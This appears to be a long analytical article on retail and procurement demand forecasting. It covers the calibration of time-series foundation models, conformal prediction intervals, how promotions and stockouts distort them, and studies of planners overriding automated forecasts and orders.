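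N-BEATS and ARIMA did badly because their intervals were too wide. The intervals were supposed to cover 50% of outcomes on average, but those from N-BEATS covered about 70% and those from ARIMA about 76%. Their intervals were more than twice as wide as the foundation models'. If every forecast with an interval above a fixed width went to human review, the review queue for the same products would be much longer with ARIMA than with a foundation model, even though demand was no less predictable.

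The M5 result probably overstates how well the foundation models would work for store orders. Department totals are smoother than sales of single products, and two of the five models had M5 data in their training sets.

Results also differ widely between models. *From Tables to Time* (2025) measured average calibration error over 81 forecasting tasks and found 0.048 for TiRex and 0.136 for Sundial. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested 14 models on 55 data set configurations, including energy, traffic and sales data. Sundial was again the worst, and its 80% intervals covered 40% of outcomes.

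Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ISOMORPH*, used a simulated supply chain of 13 sites and 50 products to compare how hard different quantities are to forecast. For customer demand, the models' average errors were 0.83 to 0.90 times the error of a simple forecast that repeats an earlier value. For the backlog of demand not yet met and the share of demand served, they were 1.5 to 7.7 times that error. These figures measure the accuracy of the central forecast, not interval coverage, but they suggest that a firm should test intervals for backlog and demand separately.

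The kind of hidden failure in the example of 1,000 products also appeared in the 14-model test. One version of the Moirai model had an overall calibration error of just 0.008 on hourly traffic speeds, which is close to perfect. But at particular hours of the day, its quantiles were wrong by up to 38 percentage points, and these errors cancelled out in the overall figure because they went in opposite directions.

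Another version of Moirai was tested on spare parts data, a case closer to stock ordering, where 79% of the recorded values were zero. Its overall error was 0.038, but among the fifth of forecasts with the highest 0.1 quantiles, 37% of outcomes fell below that quantile instead of 10%. The model's lower bounds were often too high for the parts it predicted would sell best. The many zeros distort calibration measures, so the size of this failure is uncertain.

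Many of these models are also limited to the nine quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) points out that these are enough for an 80% interval but not for a 90% or 95% one. A retailer that wants a wider interval, or an order quantity at the 0.95 quantile, has to get it some other way.

### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction can add intervals to any forecasting model by using the model's past errors. In its simplest form, called split conformal prediction, it would work like this for the pasta:

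1. Train the model on older sales and set aside 99 later periods that it has not seen.
2. Forecast each of those periods and record the size of the error, ignoring whether it was too high or too low.
3. Sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 33 packs.
4. Add 33 to the next forecast and subtract 33 from it. A forecast of 100 gets an interval of 67 to 133.

The next error and the 99 old ones make 100 errors. If nothing distinguishes the new error from the others, it is equally likely to have any rank by size, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds for any model and any shape of demand. A poor forecasting model still gets correct coverage, but its interval is wide.

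The guarantee assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the periods was equally likely. It is also an average over many forecasts, so coverage of 95% on one group of products and 45% on another can satisfy it.

Conformal prediction needs enough past errors. With only two, the next error will be larger than both one time in three, so an interval based on the larger one covers at most 67% of outcomes. A 90% interval needs at least nine errors. *pyconformal* (2026) tested a default setting that kept two errors for each forecast horizon, using data on US births, a river's flow and electricity demand. Intervals meant to cover 90% of outcomes covered 61% to 66%. With ten errors they covered about 80%, because the software used a value just above the second-largest error when it needed the largest. Split conformal prediction with all the errors known so far reached 90%,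 but its intervals were wider.

The simple method adds and subtracts the same 33 packs for every forecast, so all the intervals are equally wide and a review rule cannot rank forecasts by width. The usual remedy is to divide each error by a measure of how much that product's sales have varied, then multiply the resulting margin by the product's measure when building its interval.

### Conformal intervals on retail data

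Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, used scaled errors in this way on nine data sets from four retailers. They compared a decision-tree model, a neural network and the average of the two. For single products in single stores, each method's 80% intervals covered 79% of sales and its 95% intervals covered 95%.

This is a good result for store orders, but coverage varied by data set. For the average of the two models, coverage of the 80% intervals ranged from 71% to 94%. Coverage also fell when the researchers added up the forecasts. The three sets of 80% intervals covered only 65% to 68% of store totals, and 70% or 71% of totals for one product across all stores. A planner could reasonably trust the interval for one item's order and still be misled by the one for the store's total deliveries.

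Even at product level, the upper quantiles were less reliable than the coverage suggests. A slow seller's interval often starts at zero, and sales can't fall below zero, so nearly all the misses are above the interval. The 80% interval of the averaged forecast had almost the right coverage, but when Iyer and Dabbeeru split ties evenly, only 82% of sales fell below its upper end, the 0.9 quantile. An order at that quantile would probably run short more than one time in ten.

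The intervals were also poor at predicting whether a product would sell at all. On eight of the nine data sets, the share of the previous year's periods with no sales was a better estimate of the chance of no sales.

Under their formula, each product's interval width at a given horizon is its past variability times a number that all the products share. Ranking orders by width in units therefore puts the products with the most variable histories at the top. Nothing about this week's order can move it up the queue, so planners would see much the same products each week as they would from a fixed list.

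### When demand shifts

Sales data are rarely exchangeable, because demand changes with the season and with a product's age. In the 14-model test of foundation models, the researchers corrected each model's quantiles using a fifth of the data and tested them on the rest. The correction removed 67% of the overall calibration error when they picked that fifth at random, but 37% when they used the earliest fifth. Only the second version resembles real use, since a shop has only past sales to calibrate on.

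*Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) applied a conformal method to stock decisions on the Chinese fresh-food data that Wang and colleagues published. The researchers calibrated on some store-product pairs and tested on others within the same seven days to make exchangeability plausible. That is reasonable for testing the mathematics, but a retailer would have to calibrate on last week's errors to place this week's order.

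Conformal methods can still work well in practice. In *Conformal Predictive Distributions for Contextual Order Fulfillment Optimization*, Ye et al. (2026) predicted delivery dates for customer orders, and their two standard conformal methods came close to the stated coverage at 80%, 90% and 95%. In *conformalForecast*, Wang and Girolimetto (2026) got overall coverage near the stated level on Australian electricity prices, but coverage varied over shorter periods. According to *Retrieval-Corrected Conformal Prediction for Time Series* (2026), conformal intervals can be too wide in calm periods and too narrow in volatile ones. A rule that sends orders with wide intervals to planners would then send too many in calm periods and too few in volatile ones.

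Adaptive versions try to correct for this as they go. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) introduced the best-known one, which changes the level it aims for after each outcome:

new miss rate to aim for = old one + γ × (target miss rate − 1 if the interval missed, or − 0 if it did not)

Here γ is a small number that sets how fast the rate changes. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* used 0.005 for this method. With that value and a target of 10% misses, each miss lowers the rate by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next interval, and each hit raises the rate by 0.05 points. Nine hits cancel one miss, so in the long run the interval misses about 10% of the time even if demand shifts.

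The long-run result can take a long time to hold for a shop that orders weekly. After eleven misses in a row, the rule would have moved only from a 90% interval to roughly a 95% one. A larger γ makes the rule react faster, but it also makes the interval widths fluctuate more, and the length of the review queue would fluctuate with them.

*Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) tested adaptive methods on synthetic data that changed suddenly after 250 steps. With a 90% target, the existing methods that used the original adaptive rule averaged between 91% and 96% coverage over the whole run. But coverage over a moving window of 250 outcomes showed that the existing methods adapted poorly after the change. The paper's own method stayed close to 90% with narrower intervals.

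These results come from synthetic data, so it is not yet known how well the methods would follow a sudden change in grocery demand. Some newer variants are also untried on foundation models, according to *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026). One of them estimates the forecast's recent bias and moves the centre of the interval. That may suit ordering better than widening the interval, because a shop whose demand has fallen by 40% mainly needs a lower forecast.

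### Errors that leave the interval narrow

Some ordering errors hardly change the width of the forecast interval, or even make it narrower. If planners review only orders with wide intervals, orders with these errors go out unreviewed unless the product's interval was already wide for another reason.

The best measured example is a missing promotion. When Iyer and Dabbeeru removed planned prices, promotions and events from their models' inputs, forecasts for periods with something planned fell by between 4% and 73%, depending on the model and the data set. The falls were largest for frozen meals and soft drinks and smallest at Walmart.

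They did not report intervals for this test, but the effect can be inferred from their formula, which bases the width on past errors and not on the plan. Suppose the pasta's forecast should be 100 packs during a promotion, with an interval of 67 to 133. If nobody enters the promotion and the forecast drops by 73% to 27 packs, the interval becomes 0 to 60, which is slightly narrower than before and well below the likely demand. A rule that holds orders when the width is a large percentage of the forecast might still hold this one, but only because the forecast is so small.

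The measured evidence on sudden shifts in demand comes from the synthetic test above, while the retail example here is based on reasoning. If a rival shop opens and the pasta's average demand falls from 100 to 60 with the same spread, the interval of 67 to 133 will contain demand only about 36% of the time. The interval will be as wide on the day of the first bad order as it was the week before. An adaptive method would widen it only after several orders had gone wrong.

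Censored demand can make an interval both narrow and apparently accurate. Wang and colleagues measured the resulting bias in forecasts, but the effect on width in this example is calculated from assumed figures. Suppose true demand for the pasta averages 100 packs with a standard deviation of 20, and the shop never has more than 70 to sell. It would sell out in 93% of periods, so recorded sales would nearly always be 70. A system that didn't correct for the sellouts would produce a 90% interval of 67 to 70 packs.

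That interval would contain about 95% of recorded sales, so it would easily pass a coverage test, but it would contain only about 2% of true demand. The 0.75 quantile of recorded sales is also 70, so the newsvendor rule would keep the target at 70 and the shop would keep selling out. A firm that corrects its sales data for stockouts can avoid this problem, but only if it uses the corrected data in both the forecast and the coverage test.

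Wrong stock records affect the order after the forecast is complete, so they do not change the demand interval. The lost shipments that Baek and colleagues simulated are an example of this ordering error, not a measurement of interval width.

A false stock record can also distort the forecast. Suppose the system shows 35 packs on the shelf when there are none. The lack of sales looks the same as low demand in the data, so after enough weeks the forecast will be close to zero, with a narrow interval around it. This is also an inference, but it suggests that an unusually long run of zero sales for a product that used to sell steadily is worth checking in the shop.

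This example of a changed pack size is hypothetical. Suppose the pasta supplier switches from cases of 12 to cases of 24 and nobody updates the system. The system calculates that 48 packs are needed and orders four cases, but 96 packs arrive. The forecast and its interval are both correct. A limit on order value would not stop the order either, because the system still values it as 48 packs.

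## Company records of changed forecasts and store orders

A planner who knows about a promotion missing from the forecast, a new rival shop or a changed pack size can correct an order even when the forecast interval gives no reason to question it. Several companies have given researchers their records of what planners changed and what customers then bought. In most of these records, planners chose for themselves what to change, without a review rule that first selected the uncertain forecasts.

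### Changes to simple statistical forecasts

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, compared more than 60,000 forecasts with outcomes at four British-based companies: a medicine maker, a food maker, a maker of household cleaning products and a national retailer. On average, planners' changes improved accuracy at three of the four.

The data run from 2003 to 2005. According to *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, the companies' software used exponential smoothing or Focus forecasting. Focus forecasting tries several simple rules and keeps whichever has worked best recently. Both methods project past sales forward without accounting for upcoming events. Staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales then met to agree on a final forecast. At every company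 except the medicine maker, they named promotions as the main reason for changing a forecast.

The three manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts, and the retailer changed 8% to 14%, depending on the product group. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that four people at the retailer had more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week, which left them little chance to change more. The medicine maker spent about 80 person-hours a month on 17 review meetings. A consultant told the researchers that people in such meetings tend to change more forecasts at the start of the agenda than at the end, because they get tired and feel they have done enough.

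The results depended heavily on whether planners raised or lowered the forecast. In this table, the error is the difference between the forecast and actual sales, as a percentage of actual sales. A change is in the wrong direction if, for example, planners raised a forecast that was already too high.

| | Average error, before and after | Median error, before and after | Changes in the wrong direction |
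|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, forecast raised | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, forecast lowered | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% | 28% |
| Retailer, forecast raised | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% | 51% |
| Retailer, forecast lowered | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% | 21% |

When the manufacturers raised a forecast, the median error fell but the average error rose, because a few bad increases added more error than all the good ones removed.

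Across all the forecasts that the manufacturers changed, the average error fell by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin say that the improvement would have been more than 20 points if the companies had banned upward changes. That figure seems to be an average over the lowered forecasts alone. Averaged over all 7,405 changed forecasts, the improvement would be about 9 points, still more than double what the manufacturers achieved.

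Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, particularly about promotions, and say planners pick it up from colleagues in sales and marketing. But their measure of error also favours low forecasts. If a shop sells 100 packs, a forecast of 300 has an error of 200%, while no forecast can be too low by more than 100%. A lowered forecast can also turn out accurate because the company then supplies less and can't sell more than it supplied. Cuts were also in the wrong direction less often than increases. The percentage problem doesn't affect that count, so optimism is probably part of the explanation, although limited supply could affect the count too.

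The retailer's planners called their numbers forecasts, but Fildes and Goodwin found that the planners were often estimating how much stock to hold. If the system forecast demand of 500 units, they might enter 550 to cover all but the most extreme demand. That may be a sensible stock level, even though it is too high as an estimate of likely sales.

This habit can still lead to overstocking if the ordering system adds its own safety stock. For the pasta, the newsvendor rule turned a forecast of 100 packs into a target of 113. If a planner enters 113 as the forecast, the system adds another 13 packs and aims for about 126. The shop then pays for stock it didn't mean to hold, which lowers the chance of running out to about 10% when the costs justified a 25% chance.

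### Small changes and erratic products

Many of the changes were so small that Fildes and Goodwin compare them to leaving a calling card. Small changes were also less often in the right direction. Among the manufacturers' increases, 74% of the larger half were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller half. For decreases, the figures were 79% and 63%. The researchers attribute this to the courage a large change takes, which leads planners to make one only when they have good information.

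Banning small changes would generally have made forecasts less accurate, according to a test by Fildes and colleagues on later data from the same companies. They removed the smaller half of the changes and recalculated the errors. For the forecasts that manufacturers had lowered, the average error rose from 29.8% to 36.0%. It also rose for the manufacturers' increases and the retailer's decreases, and barely changed for the retailer's increases. Small cuts had usually moved forecasts in the right direction, but not far enough, so removing them lost a modest benefit.

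They also tried correcting the planners' changes with a formula that weighted each change according to how such changes had turned out in earlier data. For forecasts that the manufacturers had raised, this reduced the average error from 42.5% to 32.9%, slightly above the 32.3% error of the system's own forecasts. For forecasts that the retailer had lowered, it reduced the error from 23.6% to 18.9%, well below the system's 35.2%.

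The same data offer some evidence against sending planners the most uncertain forecasts. Fildes and colleagues divided the products by how much their sales varied relative to the average, and found that planners' changes improved accuracy more on the steadier products. A rule that sends planners the forecasts with the widest intervals would tend to pick the erratic ones. The finding fits the example of the hot sauce and the bottled water, but it isn't conclusive. Erratic products have more periods with very low sales, when even a small miss is a large percentage error, so the measure may exaggerate the harm that planners did there.

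### Changes to machine-learning forecasts

Newer forecasting software often accounts for weather and discounts, which leaves planners less to add. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) examines 30 million forecasts that an AI company's system made for a large European retailer in 2019. Each forecast covered one product in one store on one day. On average, planners' changes didn't make the forecasts more accurate.

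Planners changed about 5% of the forecasts, or roughly 1.5 million, and half of those changes were improvements, according to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from KLU, the German logistics university that led the study. One reason other changes didn't help was that planners counted the same information twice. For example, if the system has already raised its ice cream forecast from 50 tubs to 80 because the weekend will be hot, a planner who sees the weather report and adds another 30 tubs is counting the heat twice.

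As at the British companies, the direction of the change mattered. Large increases, such as doubling the forecast, were more common than large decreases but often inaccurate. Large decreases were generally more accurate. In certain cases, a change had a more than 70% chance of helping, which KLU connects with knowledge the system lacked, such as a local event or a competitor's actions.

Planners also changed forecasts in other cases. Price, freshness and discounts were important in deciding which ones they changed. KLU says they paid more attention to expensive products, although a high price adds nothing to what a planner knows about demand.

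Better software may partly explain why planners stopped improving forecasts after 2003–2005, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Planners' increases had made the British retailer's forecasts much worse too. Retailers also forecast far more items than manufacturers do, so their planners have less time for each one.

*Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) draws on two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 records from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI one. People made smaller changes as the forecasts improved, which is what a firm would want. They also reacted more strongly to errors by a system they knew was AI than to similar errors by a traditional model. The researchers think this is because people expected more of the AI. A large correction is useful if the error came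 from a fault that will recur, but it makes the next forecast worse if the error was due to chance.

### The bakery that forecast less and sold less

In *Exploring the Synergies in Human-AI Hybrids*, Fahse and Schmitt (2023) studied more than 1.4 million forecasting decisions at a bakery business over 69 months, during which it introduced an AI system to forecast sales. Staff soon came to rely on the system, and forecast errors fell. Errors were larger when staff overrode it.

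Although those figures alone supported stopping the overrides, the bakery's forecasts also drifted down over time, and sales fell with them. The system was meant to reduce forecast error and therefore overproduction, but Fahse and Schmitt conclude that the smallest forecast error doesn't always give the best business result.

Suppose, for example, that customers want 100 rolls. If the forecast is 90 and the bakery makes that many, it sells them all and the records show no error. If staff raise the figure to 110, the bakery sells 100 and throws away 10, and the records show an error of 10, although the shop sold ten more rolls. Whether those ten sales were worth ten wasted rolls depends on the profit on a roll and the cost of making one, and forecast error includes neither. Some of the overrides that raised the bakery's error may therefore have been good for business, but the error figures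 don't show how many.

Staff may also have had aims that weren't built into the system. In *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025) analysed almost a million decisions at a bakery chain in Central Europe and interviewed employees. They found that bakers overruled the forecasts deliberately. Sometimes the bakers relied on what they observed with their own senses, which wasn't in the data. They also acted on reasons of craft that went against economic efficiency. A baker who accepts a lower profit for the sake of the craft hasn't misjudged demand, so a better forecast won't settle any disagreement the owner may have with that choice.

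### Orders that managers moved to quieter days

In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, store managers also had a reason that the system ignored. They moved orders to quieter days to spread out the handling work. They were changing proposed store orders, not forecasts. The data come from five stores of one supermarket chain and date from 2007 or earlier, since a working paper with the same figures appeared that year.

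The researchers think managers were also responding to a second factor that the system left out, the chance to sell more by keeping the shelves better stocked. Several features of a product helped explain how far managers brought its orders forward, including case size relative to average demand, shelf space, product variety and demand uncertainty.

An analyst could easily mistake an order moved to another day for an error. Suppose the system plans to order nothing on Thursday and 48 packs of pasta on Saturday, but the manager orders the 48 packs on Thursday. The system counts them as stock on order and proposes nothing on Saturday, so the shop buys the same amount two days earlier. An analyst who compares Thursday's order only with demand up to the next delivery will record the 48 packs as excess. A study of forecast accuracy would miss the override because the forecast hasn't changed.

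The researchers then built a formula that learned from the managers' changes and applied them to the system's orders. It spread the handling work more evenly than the managers had, while keeping a similar average number of days' stock. They based it on an older theory of management, which holds that managers usually respond to the right things but inconsistently. A formula can apply the sensible part of their response every time.

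This suggests that override records are useful for more than judging planners. If many overrides share a cause that the firm can measure, the firm can build that cause into the system. Planners then have more time for events no formula could have predicted, such as roadworks outside a shop.

### Cuts to orders after a stockout

Most records don't include the reason for an override. In a study of warehouse packing, Sun and colleagues (2022) distinguish informed changes, which people make because they have information the algorithm lacks, from uninformed ones, which they make because they don't understand its advice. A manager may also give in to pressure. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* reports that managers tended to accept the wishes of independent store owners, which made the forecasts worse. Some of those owners saw the prediction model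 as a sales ploy.

*Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* tests a way of spotting one kind of uninformed override from order records alone. Suppose a shop receives ten portions of lasagne and sells out two days before the next delivery. The system estimates that customers would have bought 16 and proposes ordering 16. The employee sees that the shop sold ten, decides that 16 is too many and orders ten, so the shop will probably run out again. The researchers call this censorship bias, because the employee treats censored sales, which were limited by the stock available, as if they were demand. The bias had already appeared in laboratory experiments, but nobody had shown that it happened in real shops with an automated system.

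The data come from three stores of an upmarket European chain, which had used its ordering system for more than three years. The system combined sales forecasts with newsvendor calculations, and staff couldn't see how it worked. The study covers packaged meat and chilled ready meals that were not on promotion. Staff had a fixed salary and a bonus that depended on the store's annual profit, so they had no obvious reason to prefer running out of stock. Their screen labelled past sales as "sales", not "demand", so the label didn't cause staff to confuse the two.

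Staff were more likely to cut a proposed order, and less likely to increase it, if the product had run out in the previous week, though one might have expected the opposite. They cut 20.7% of proposed orders after a stockout, compared with 14.6% otherwise, and increased 3.5%, compared with 6.1% otherwise.

Products that run out may differ from other products in ways that also lead to cuts, so the researchers adjusted for factors including the size of the proposal, the price, the weather, the stock on hand and the store. After this adjustment, a recent stockout still raised the chance of a cut by 1.9 percentage points, on a base rate of 8.6%. This is a relative increase of 22%, compared with 41% in the raw figures. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 3.7 points. The base rate is lower than 14.6% because it covers all 20,787 decisions, including the many days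 when the system proposed no order and there was nothing to cut.

The size of a proposal relative to the past week's orders influenced staff more strongly, which fits anchoring, the habit of judging a number against a familiar one. Anchoring can also affect staff after a stockout, because a system that corrects for lost sales will propose more than usual.

An experienced employee might also cut an order after a stockout because they know the system has overestimated the lost sales, as one of the methods tested by Wang and colleagues did for slow sellers. The researchers who studied these order changes report that their results held when they allowed for reactions to the lost-sales estimate, efforts to even out the workload and several other explanations. The pattern is consistent with censorship bias, but they had no record of what the employees were thinking, so they could not prove it in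 any single case.

The researchers also measured demand uncertainty in two ways: how far the past week's sales had strayed from the usual weekday pattern, and the spread of daily forecast errors relative to sales. Neither significantly predicted cuts. The estimated effect was close to zero for the spread of forecast errors and 2.9 points for deviation from the weekday pattern. The interval for the latter ran from −1.0 to 6.8, so a real effect is possible.

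Staff checked every proposal and were more likely to cut large orders, orders for expensive products and orders for very hot days. This suggests that uncertainty didn't prompt them to step in. A firm that used wide forecast intervals to choose orders for review would direct staff to different orders from the ones they tended to cut. The records don't show what would happen if the system showed staff only the uncertain proposals.

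### How much harm the cuts did

After a cut, the model's predicted chance of a stockout was 0.37 if the product had recently run out and 0.15 if it hadn't. Both figures cover the time between the order's delivery and the next possible delivery, with all other variables at their averages.

Staff had cut the order in both cases, so the gap of 22 points does not measure the harm done by the cut. In the model, a product that has recently run out is more likely to run out again even if nobody changes the order. A rough calculation from the published coefficients puts the chance of another stockout at about 0.31 if a cut after a stockout did no more harm than any other cut. By that estimate, only about 6 of the 22 points come from the cut being especially harmful after a stockout.

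To decide whether to stop such cuts, a firm needs to know what would have happened if staff had left the orders alone. The researchers tried to estimate this with a second set of data, collected a year later from two other stores, in which staff made 842 cuts and 154 of them were followed by a stockout. They compared three rules for blocking a cut, and in each case worked out what would have happened with the system's original quantity. They used the average cut, eight units, to separate small cuts from large ones.

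| Cuts that the rule blocks | Number blocked | Blocked cuts that had led to a stockout | Share of the 154 stockouts | Change in profit | Change in stockholding cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than average | 549 | 111 (20%) | 72.1% | +0.60% | +4.10% |
| Larger than average | 293 | 43 (15%) | 27.9% | +1.34% | +3.58% |
| After a recent stockout | 128 | 51 (40%) | 33.1% | +1.05% | +1.02% |

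Blocking small cuts would have prevented the most stockouts, but only because it would have blocked nearly two-thirds of all cuts. Four in five of those blocked cuts had reduced stock without causing a stockout. The rule based on recent stockouts is much better targeted, as it would have blocked 15% of the cuts and prevented a third of the stockouts that followed cuts.

The percentages for profit and stockholding cost aren't directly comparable, because a unit sold earned on average 4.14 times what it cost to hold a unit in stock, including expected waste. The researchers therefore multiplied the profit figures by 4.14. After this conversion, the gain from blocking small cuts is about 2.5, which is less than the cost of 4.10. For large cuts the gain is about 5.5 against a cost of 3.58, and for cuts after a stockout it is about 4.3 against 1.02. The conversion is approximate because it applies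 a ratio for single units to percentage changes in two different totals, but the gain from blocking cuts after a stockout exceeds the cost by a wide margin.

### Why the blocking rules are still a simulation

The profit from blocking the cuts is an estimate, because no store blocked them. The researchers took orders that staff had already cut, restored the system's quantity and used their own sales forecast to estimate how much more the shop would have sold. If that forecast was too high, so was the estimated profit. However, they developed the idea on three stores and tested it on two others, which is fairer than developing and testing it on the same orders.

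The 33.1% includes every stockout that followed a cut the rule would have blocked, even though some of them would have happened anyway. Suppose a shop has no lasagne left when the delivery comes, and an employee has cut the proposed order from 16 portions to 10. If customers want 13 before the next delivery, the cut causes the stockout. If they want 20, the shop would have run out even with 16, but it would have sold six more portions and kept lasagne available for longer. The share of stockouts that the rule would have prevented is therefore probably lower than 33.1%, although the larger order would have increased sales in both cases.

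The figure is also a share of only the stockouts that followed cuts. A shop's total stockouts would fall by less, because products also run out after unchanged orders.

The calculation also treats each cut separately. In a real shop, restoring the 16 portions would leave more stock on the shelf, so the system would propose less next time. An employee who couldn't cut today's order might cut a later one once the seven days after the stockout had passed. Customers might also buy a different ready meal when the lasagne runs out, which would make the stockout less costly than in the simulation. But the researchers left out the cost of annoying customers, and including it would strengthen the case for blocking.

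The rule would also block some informed cuts. If the lasagne ran out because one customer bought eight portions for a party, the employee knows that next week's demand will be normal, but the system may forecast higher demand from the early sellout and propose too much. Of the 128 cuts that the rule would have blocked, 77 weren't followed by a stockout, and some of those may have been informed.

The researchers suggest that a warning might be enough, though they didn't test one. The screen could show employees that the product ran out last week and that its sales understate demand, and leave the decision to them.

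### Orders that planners chose, and orders they left alone

Planners at the British manufacturers were evidently able to find some of the forecasts that needed attention, though they changed many of them badly. The system's median error was 13.6% on the forecasts they left alone and a little over 20% on those they changed.

The gains in the company records come largely from planners who picked their own cases, so they may overstate what a review rule based on uncertainty would achieve. The records also make it hard to predict what planners would do with a queue that someone else had chosen. A planner who lowers a forecast after a customer calls has a reason, but the same planner, given 40 forecasts with wide intervals, may have no such reason to change most of them.

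Comparisons between changed and unchanged orders are also distorted because staff choose which orders to change. If they cut orders for products that they correctly expect to sell badly, those products may run out less often than others, and the cuts will look safer than they are. The supermarket researchers used a model that allows for unrecorded influences on both the cut and the stockout. They found a modest negative link, meaning that the unrecorded influences that led staff to cut an order also tended to make a stockout less likely, as one would expect if some of the cuts were informed. A statistical model can correct for this only if its assumptions are right, while a field experiment can avoid the problem by randomly choosing which staff may make changes.

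Errors that planners left unchanged are rarely counted, but the British study includes some evidence of them. For the forecasts that manufacturers didn't change, Fildes and colleagues compared the system with the simplest method, repeating the last period's sales. The system's median error was lower, at 13.6% compared with 22.2%, but its average error was higher, at 60.5% compared with 37.5%. Most of the unchanged forecasts were good, but some were so bad that repeating the last period's sales would have been much more accurate. The researchers think planners may have missed a limited number of cases where they should have changed the forecast in light of the latest sales figure.

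Half of the planners' changes at the European retailer helped, but this does not show how many of the roughly 28.5 million unchanged forecasts they could have improved. The supermarket simulation has a similar gap because it starts from orders that staff cut.

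## Procurement records and a model that predicts useful changes

A firm can use its records of past overrides to choose which orders planners review. Imdahl, Schmidt and Hoberg (2025), in *Targeted Automation and Sustaining Human-AI Learning*, tried this with four years of purchasing data from a large maker of materials-handling equipment, a category that includes forklift trucks. They trained models to predict which recommended orders a planner would improve. The planner would review those orders, and the rest would go out automatically.

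### 3,500 changes in 100,000 reviews

The early figures come from Imdahl (2023), a talk in *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making* that drew on a 2022 draft of the paper. Planners had changed 3.5% of the recommendations, and 40% of those changes were improvements. At those rates, 100,000 reviews would lead to 3,500 changes, of which 1,400 would be improvements and the other 2,100 would be either harmful or neutral. Planners reviewed about 71 orders for each one they improved.

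The draft model would have automated more than 70% of the orders. Among the orders it held back, planners had changed 5.9%, and 47% of those changes were improvements. The table below assumes that the automated share is exactly 70% and that all the percentages describe the same mix of orders. The last row uses invented amounts: a useful change gains €100, any other change loses €30, and each review costs €1 of the planner's time.

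| Per 100,000 recommendations | Review everything | Review a random 30% | Review the draft model's 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | 3,500 | 1,050 | 1,770 |
| Improvements | 1,400 | 420 | 832 |
| Other changes | 2,100 | 630 | 938 |
| Net value of review | −€23,000 | −€6,900 | about +€25,000 |

The model's queue keeps 59% of the improvements with 30% of the work, about twice what a random queue of the same size would keep. It also loses 568 improvements, about a third of the changes that automation would have prevented.

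At these costs, reviewing every order is worse than reviewing none, and only reviewing the selected queue saves more than it costs. But if a useful change were worth €50, reviewing the same queue would lose about €17,000, and the firm should hold far fewer orders or none.

### What led planners to change an order

*Human-machine interaction in order decisions*, the abstract of a talk at ERIM, a management research institute in Rotterdam, looks at when planners at such a manufacturer step in. It covers about 180,000 order decisions. The researchers modelled orders, items and planners as three levels, which helps to separate the effect of an item from the habits of the planner who handles it.

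Planners changed the recommendation when the item was important for production and when lead time and supply uncertainty were high. The researchers also examined demand variability, but the abstract doesn't list it among the conditions that prompted a change.

Supply uncertainty can matter a great deal without affecting a forecast of weekly demand. Take a factory that uses 20 axles a week on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and waits an average of four weeks for delivery. If demand and lead time are independent, the standard deviation of demand during the wait is

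√(average lead time × weekly standard deviation² + average weekly demand² × lead-time standard deviation²)

Suppose weekly demand averages 20 axles with a standard deviation of 4, and the average lead time is four weeks. If the supplier always delivers on time, demand over the lead time has a standard deviation of √(4 × 16), or 8 axles. If the lead time has a standard deviation of one week, the figure is √(64 + 400), or about 22 axles. The 90% interval for weekly demand is 13 to 27 axles in both cases, so a review rule based on that interval would treat the two suppliers alike.

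Planners tended to change orders to suit their incentives. They raised orders as uncertainty increased and lowered them to reduce the value of stock. But when supply uncertainty was high, they significantly cut the recommended quantity, which surprised the researchers. An unreliable supplier is normally a reason to hold more stock. The system may already have added that stock, and planners may have thought it excessive, but this is a guess. The analysis covers only the frequency and direction of changes, so it can't show whether the cuts were mistakes.

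The manufacturer may be the same one that Imdahl and colleagues studied. Neither abstract names its firm, but both describe purchasing decisions at a maker of materials-handling equipment. KLU's *Publications of Prof. Dr. Kai Hoberg* lists other research with such a company, including a study of purchasing contracts for 863 parts. Since a single firm is plausible but unproven, the two analyses shouldn't count as evidence from two independent companies.

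### What the model predicts

Imdahl and colleagues count a recommendation as a positive case only if the planner changes it and the change improves it. Recommendations that the planner leaves alone or changes without improving are negative cases. A model that predicted only whether planners would change a recommendation would also put in the review queue the ones they tend to change without improving.

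Review improves few orders, so accuracy is a poor measure of the model. With the draft's figures, a model that predicted "no improvement" for every order would be right 98.6% of the time but would never send a planner anything. A better measure is the share of improvements the model keeps for a given number of reviews. The model doesn't have to work out the right quantity, which remains the planner's job.

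The published abstract doesn't list the model's inputs. The analysis of 180,000 decisions suggests they could include the item's importance for production, its lead time and the supplier's record. The firm must know every input when the system proposes the order, so the model can't use the eventual delivery date, even though it would be an excellent predictor.

Neither the slides nor the abstract explains how the researchers judged whether a change was an improvement, and the 40% success rate could be quite different under another measure. If the system recommends 80 axles, the planner orders 120 and the factory needs 90, the recommendation is 10 short and the planner's order is 30 over. The planner made the order worse if the measure is distance from the right quantity. But if each missing axle delays a truck at a cost of €500 and each spare one costs €5 to store, the planner reduced the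 loss from €5,000 to €150.

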